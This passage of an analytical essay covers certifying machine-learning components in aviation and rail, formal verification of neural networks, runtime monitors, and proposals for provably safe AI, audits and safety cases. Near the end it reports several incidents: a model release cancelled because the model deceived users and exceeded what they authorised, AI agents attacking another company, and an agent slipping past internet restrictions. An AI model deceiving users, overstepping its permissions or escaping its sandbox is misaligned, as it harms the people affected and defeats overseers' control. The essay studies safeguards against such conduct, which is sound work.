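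They would also have to show that the network still works after they move it to the aircraft. Engineers often train a network on large computers and then round its weights so that it fits on a small one. Rounding changes the network slightly, so the laboratory test results may not apply to the rounded version.

EASA also sorts AI systems into levels by how much they do without a person. A Level 1 system assists people, a Level 2 system acts under their supervision, and a Level 3 system may act with little or no human involvement. These levels are easy to confuse with software levels A to E, but a Level 1 system can still be dangerous if a crew acts on its bad advice.

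On 10 November 2025, EASA published proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to each area of aviation. But when EASA (2026) summarised its work for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it mentioned only the first proposal. In June, it had released a third concept paper for comment, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to *reinforcement learning*, where a system learns by trial and error.

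The FAA started from individual products. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page acknowledges that traditional design assurance isn't enough for machine learning. The agency's August 2024 roadmap nevertheless tells applicants to use existing rules wherever they can, and the FAA settles new problems case by case. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. According to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that "learning" AI may adapt in ways that make it less safe than the system the agency approved.

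The FAA's best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace tool that uses a small neural network instead of a slower conventional calculation to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose it as a trial because mistakes would matter little, and it is rated at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that such a network complies with the rules. Darren Cofer, one of the three people who report this, works for Collins.

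The joint committee's standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is meant to give both regulators a common method, but its development has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, now due at the end of 2026.

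| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Limit on learned components |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept papers | Second issue in force as guidance since 2024; third issue in draft | Level C at first |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; consultation over | Reportedly excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024; not a rule | None stated, but starts with uses such as Level D advice |
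| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Level C |

The limit in the second row comes from *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone-rules blog 120magl, so it needs checking against the proposal. The post also lists assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. The joint committee's draft stops at AL3, its equivalent of Level C. If the two scales match, EASA's proposal allows for something stricter than Level C.

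Bezzecchi's group expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September summary doesn't mention any, although it is mostly about guidance.

The two regulators also disagree about evidence. The FAA complains that the draft standard focuses on how people develop a network rather than on the finished network. It wants applicants to measure, for example, how far the outputs are from the right answers and how much they change when the input changes slightly. The complaint is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But two runway networks can get the same test score even if only one was trained on pictures of snow. If the test pictures contain no snow either, the records of the training data may be the only way to discover the difference.

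### Why the limit is at Level C

The committee says it stopped at Level C because of novelty, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say that its members have not agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B. The zero-failure rule may be another reason. To support the limit for a "major" failure, the kind that leads to Level C, a manufacturer needs 300,000 hours without one, which it could plausibly collect from recorded flights and simulation. The limit for a catastrophic failure requires three billion failure-free hours.

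For ordinary Level A software, regulators rely on requirements, reviews and tests instead of a numerical target. This approach is much harder to apply to a trained network because nobody can review the weights against a design, so most of the evidence is statistical. EASA asks applicants for a quantified limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data.

Even the 300,000 hours would count only if the conditions were typical of future use. Ten thousand pictures taken at one airport on one sunny afternoon are closer to a single test than to ten thousand separate ones, because the conditions barely vary.

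### Railways and general industrial safety

Railway authorities don't seem to have published anything as detailed as EASA's papers. The 2011 edition of EN 50128 mentions artificial intelligence only as a way for a program to correct its own faults. It rates this use "not recommended" from SIL1 to SIL4. A supplier can depart from that rating if it documents its reasons, as it can with techniques the standard recommends.

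The nearest counterpart in general industrial safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It sorts AI into three classes: AI that developers can assess under existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, and a supplier can't use it to get a learned component certified at a particular SIL.

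### What people have proved about networks

Engineers can prove things about a network even though nobody designed its weights. Most networks contain many units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two such units, and this output:

y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

Suppose the goal is to prove that y never exceeds 1. A tool that calculates the range of each unit separately finds that the first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it concludes that y could be anything from −1 to 2. The tool therefore raises a false alarm, as abstract interpretation sometimes does for ordinary programs. A more exact tool considers two cases. If x is negative, the second unit gives 0 and y = x + 1, which is less than 1. Otherwise y = (x + 1) − x = 1. Therefore, y never exceeds 1.

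Each unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could require 2³⁰⁰, far more than any computer could check one by one. Practical tools calculate ranges first and split into cases only where necessary.

The standard test problem is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, but the table took up more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table, and together they take up about three megabytes. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 weights. It takes five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and advises a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right, or no action.

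Guy Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to prove ten properties of these networks. One was that the network never advises the drone to do nothing when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved this for 42 networks in about eight hours of total computing time. Another property took 50 hours for a single network, and a third property was still unproved when the time ran out. They also found an input for which one network gave advice it should not have given.

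Verification tools have since become much faster, and by 2022 their yearly competition included an image classifier with 138 million weights. For that classifier, however, the tools only had to check whether small changes to a given picture could change the answer. This is a much narrower property than the ACAS Xu one, which covers every approach from straight ahead within the specified ranges.

What engineers can prove about a network depends more on the kind of input it takes than on its size. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a formula, but nobody knows how to write "a truck is on the runway" as a formula about the brightness of pixels. For the runway camera, engineers can prove only that the network's answer stays the same for images close to the ones they have.

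Europe's main project on formal methods for this purpose had a similar focus. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023) concentrates on *robustness*, which here means that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output. If f is the network and x an input, the property is

|x′ − x| ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

The project tried this on a Collins network that estimates how long a machine part will last. The required property is that if a sensor reading changes by less than ε, the estimate changes by no more than δ, for example 20 hours. This is useful because a noisy sensor shouldn't make the estimate jump from 500 hours to 50. But a network that always output "500 hours" would also satisfy the property. John McLean's System Z exposed the same kind of weakness in the policy behind the Orange Book.

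EASA and Collins proposed using such proofs to meet some of EASA's objectives, but concluded that the tools needed more work before they could handle networks with many inputs. The results went into a larger EASA research project, which chose ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases. The other two, transcribing air traffic radio and inspecting parts from photographs, have inputs that are much harder to describe in a formula.

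Each of these networks has fixed weights and performs one narrow task. EASA initially accepts only networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service. If someone retrains a network, even to improve it, any proof about the old weights no longer applies.

### Putting a conventional monitor around the network

Engineers can avoid proving anything about a neural network if a simpler program checks its decisions and takes over when necessary. Railways have supervised drivers this way for decades. On SACEM, the driver controlled the train and a computer braked if he went too fast, so nobody had to prove that the driver was reliable.

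Suppose a network drives a metro train. The monitor knows the train's speed v, the distance d to the point it must not pass, the braking rate a, and the delay t before the brakes take effect. It lets the network continue only while

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 2 seconds and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the train needs 40 + 200 = 240 metres to stop. If the limit is 300 metres ahead, the network stays in control. Once less than 240 metres remain, the monitor applies the brakes. The delay must include the wait until the monitor's next check, and the speed must be the highest the train could reach before the brakes take effect.

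Matra could have derived such a monitor with B and proved it in the usual way. The proof would not depend on the network, so it would stay valid if someone retrained the network or replaced it with one a thousand times larger. The network could still brake badly or miss every platform, but it couldn't take the train past the limit as long as the brakes worked and the data were correct.

The arrangement needs a safe fallback. A train has an unusually good one because it can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its monitor might instead hand control to a simpler autopilot or to the pilots. Boeing's mistake with MCAS shows how easily engineers can misjudge how pilots will respond to the unexpected. A monitor that can overrule everything else also has to be right about when to act, since on Qantas flight 72 a function meant to prevent a stall caused the dive.

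Monitoring also needs a condition that a simple program can check. The braking formula uses four numbers that ordinary equipment can supply. For the runway camera, checking the answer "clear" means finding out whether there is a truck, which is the network's own task. Radar might provide an independent check, but if the radar is reliable enough for that, the aircraft may not need the network. A monitor can reject pictures that are too dark or blurred, but this doesn't show that the network is right about the remaining pictures.

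Regulators have been cautious about giving credit for this kind of design. EASA is considering monitors as one way of meeting its objectives, but a learned component doesn't get a lower assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. The FAA took the same position on Collins's altitude tool. A manufacturer would therefore have to show that the monitor catches the network's dangerous outputs and that a single fault can't make both fail. For example, if both get the distance to the next train from the same faulty sensor, the monitor could approve a movement that causes a collision.

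## What the record implies for proposals to require verified AI

Some AI researchers want governments to require proofs about systems far more general than a collision-avoidance network. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers should run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed safety standards. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

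The proposal extends *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. The supplier of the file server would send its program with a proof that nobody can open a document above their clearance. The customer's computer would check the proof before running the program. A proof can take years to find but is quick to check, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker only 300 lines long. The customer wouldn't have to trust the supplier or the tool that found the proof. RATP, by contrast, needed two extra provers and a committee to satisfy itself that its prover was sound.

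Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the proved programs would generally not be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn to do a job, and other AI tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof. They compare the scheme to drug regulation, except that computer hardware would enforce it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) would let developers keep the network and add three things. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. For the metro train driven by a network, the world model would describe the brakes and the delay, the specification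 would forbid passing the limit, and the verifier would check the braking formula.

Such a guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the system takes one step per second and the model has a one-in-a-million chance (ε) of being wrong at each step, the proof guarantees a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a day, but only 7% for 30 days. The true chances may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. To guarantee no more than one catastrophe in a billion hours, ε would have to be about one in 3.6 trillion. Establishing that by checking the model's predictions would take three billion hours without an error, as long as testing the system itself. The proof helps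 only if people have a better reason to trust the model, as they do for the physics of a braking train.

### What each side can take from the precedents

A sceptic can point out that very few products reached class A1 or EAL7, and that most of those at EAL7 were one-way links or parts of smart cards. The LOCK project spent about $23 million without getting a certificate, and the NSA gave up on its separation kernel profile.

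A supporter can answer that the work got done where somebody insisted, as RATP did in Paris and regulators do in aviation.

The aviation precedent supports strict rules more than it supports requiring formal proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues want standards for dangerous AI at least as strict as those for aircraft, and argue that tests alone can't meet them. But Level A, the strictest level for aviation software, doesn't require proofs. They also cite the fall in bridge collapses, from about a quarter of bridges within a decade in the 1870s to fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. This is a good argument for theory, but bridge builders didn't have to supply formal proofs either.

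### Four conditions that Paris met

RATP could say exactly what it wanted proved, the software was small and simple enough to prove, the software rarely changed, and the supplier could not win the contract without the proof. Most A1 projects failed at least one of these conditions. General-purpose AI currently has trouble meeting each of the four.

The hardest part of verifying an AI system is specifying the property to be proved. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but then someone would have to establish what it believes. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level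 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. The rules proved for trains and kernels belong at about Level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier properties, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They call this "quite easy" to specify. It is easier than defining harm, but the property would still hold if a thief worked out a PIN by timing the login program, because the thief would then have valid credentials.

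Size is the next obstacle. The networks behind chatbots are far larger than seL4 or the ACAS Xu networks, and Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to translate them into provable code depends on unfinished research. They concede that the translation may need AGI-level AI, which some researchers think would be too late. Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid proving anything about the network by checking its outputs, but their world model may then have to include people. They suggest allowing for a range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting it exactly.

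New AI models also come out much faster than certificates. Gemalto's card software got its EAL7 certificate 29 months after the card's EAL5+ one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI had found that the newer model deceived users more and exceeded what they had authorised. Developers partly choose this pace, though. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

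Governments have the most power over the fourth condition, whether anyone can avoid the rules by going elsewhere. California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws on the most advanced AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together these laws set a national standard in practice, because developers of such models will operate in those states. But state laws have little power over someone abroad who runs a downloaded model privately. Partly for this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that can't run unproved code. That would require agreement among chip makers worldwide, and also strong evidence about the chips, which was a source of trouble for the NSA's profile. Even if no one could avoid the law, someone would still have to work out how to specify harm.

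### Dickson's critique and the replies

The best-known criticism of these proposals is Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs can only be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers formally verified the onboard software, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting conditions to predict how complicated systems will behave. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

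Nora Ammann, who helped write the guaranteed safe AI paper, answers Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but says that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without specifying the temperature. An engineer who proves that the system is safe at every temperature below 50 doesn't need complete starting data. Ammann also thinks Dickson wrongly treats guarantees as all or nothing, since an engineer could prove, for example, that the chance of overheating is at most 1%.

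One proposal for short periods is to pair an advanced controller with a simpler one. The verifier only has to show that for the next couple of steps the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. The metro monitor works similarly. Another monitor would watch for events the world model had ruled out and switch to a more cautious policy if one occurred.

In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that such cautious models could be both correct and useful. The objection has merit, because a model that allows any temperature up to 1,000 degrees is almost certainly correct, but few designs would be safe under it. The critic also says that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This is less convincing, since a monitor can check the assumptions behind a proof, as METEOR's coded processor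 did.

The accident record mostly supports Dickson's view of where proofs fall short. On Qantas flight 72, for example, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. The same accident illustrates Ammann's answer, because a model that let the faulty unit report any values would have covered the spikes without anyone having to predict them. Such a model is possible because a faulty sensor can only report wrong numbers, whereas nobody has a similarly simple description of everything a person might do with a chatbot's advice.

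### What changes when AI writes the proofs

People wrote the proofs in this record or guided the tools that did, so the old costs may no longer apply. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering a method, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI's help, and AI to do most of the rest. In support, they note that AI proved 56.5% of the theorems in the MetaMath collection in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022.

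In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and others published a closer test in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They gave general-purpose language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met the specifications. The success rate was 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, so newer models probably do better. But the programs were far smaller than an operating system, and the models did not have to write the specifications. The results therefore don't show whether AI can write a correct specification for a large system, or how much it would cost to prove that the system meets it.

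How much a buyer would save by having a machine write the proofs depends on what the proofs cover. On seL4, proof took about 90% of the effort, counting the reusable tools, so automating it would have removed most of the cost. On SHOLIS, the two kinds of proof took 6.5% of the effort. On LOCK, which had only a design proof, proof and covert channel analysis took about 3% of the hours, so even free proofs would barely have changed the budget.

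| Old cost | Example from the record | Would cheap proofs lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a code proof | seL4's 20 person-years | Yes, greatly |
| Redoing a proof after a change | Moving seL4 to another processor | Yes, if the specification and the model of the hardware are ready |
| Writing the specification | LOCK's 21,635 hours, including lemmas | Partly, because AI can write a draft |
| Checking that the specification is right | RATP's 400 criticisms of METEOR's specifications | Only a little |
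| Assessing hardware and data | The one circuit board certified for INTEGRITY-178B | Only a little |
| Independent evaluation | SCOMP's arguments over the Orange Book's wording | Partly, because a small program can check the proof |

Proofs that are easy to produce could also bring back the danger that worried RATP on SACEM, that postconditions would be copied from faulty code. An AI that writes both the specification and the program could repeat one misunderstanding in both, and could write them much faster than a person can read them. A 300-line checker would accept the result because the program would match its specification. If people check specifications only by asking another copy of the same AI, they may get little independent evidence.

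### A verified core around unverified software

People who disagree about proving AI safe often agree about proving ordinary software secure. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to develop verified software. He objects to treating that work as a substitute for AI safety work, and thinks verified tools couldn't compete with generally capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro also list secure computers and critical infrastructure among the first things to work on.

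The best practical evidence comes from HACMS, a programme that DARPA started in 2012 to protect vehicles from hackers. On one test vehicle, Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and kept ordinary Linux software in a separate partition. In 2015, DARPA gave a team of professional hackers control of the Linux partition and six weeks to attack the rest. They could not break out of the partition or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

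Nobody had to verify Linux, just as nobody would have to verify the network that drives the metro train. The failed attack on the aircraft is also a fairer test of a proved system than the lack of reported attacks on A1 systems, because skilled people had time, access and permission to report what they found. But only one team attacked one aircraft, and its failure doesn't rule out a flaw that better attackers could use.

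AI developers already put similar barriers around their models. OpenAI says it isolates models in sandboxes and virtual machines on clusters cut off from the internet, and uses its strongest models to look for ways out. It says a July 2026 incident, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. A proved kernel could strengthen those barriers, and engineers know how to state the property "no message leaves this partition except through the filter."

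A proof would still not correct a bad list of permissions. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. If the permitted flows had included that gap, even a perfectly verified kernel would have let the agent through. A kernel also cannot assess the content of the messages it is supposed to allow. Users want to receive the AI's answers, just as the Standard Mail Guard's customers wanted their email to go through, and a harmful answer uses the same route as a helpful one.

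### Audits and safety cases in 2026

So far, governments and developers have mostly adopted audits and written safety arguments for *frontier AI*, the most capable general models. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later.

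Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must assess a developer's internal controls and judge whether the developer substantially complies with the Act. Auditors need expertise in frontier model safety and must have no financial conflicts. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Supporters of audits had failed to get them into the California and New York laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives people time to build the necessary expertise. RATP's experience suggests this time matters, because it had trained its own specialists before it required proof on METEOR.

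It is much easier to audit whether a developer followed its procedures than to verify that its model is safe. But a compliance audit is weaker evidence of safety, because a developer could follow all its procedures and still train a dangerous model.

A *safety case* addresses the model more directly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted this approach in place of compulsory proof. A safety case may include proofs, but it can also use tests, monitoring and physical barriers, so developers can start building one before anyone knows how to specify harm.

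On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover this kind of training but not the model's later use. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next.

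Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Any of the senior reviewers can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors must also get enough access to check the argument.

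The dissenting report is a little like RATP's second validation of METEOR, but RATP's engineers worked for the customer, not for the company whose software they criticised. At OpenAI, the author of the report and the people with vetoes all work for the developer, which loses time and money when it stops a run. Outside auditors could provide some of the missing independence if they examine the safety case itself, not just whether the company followed its procedure.

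Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Aircraft manufacturers helped write aviation's rules too, but regulators enforce them.
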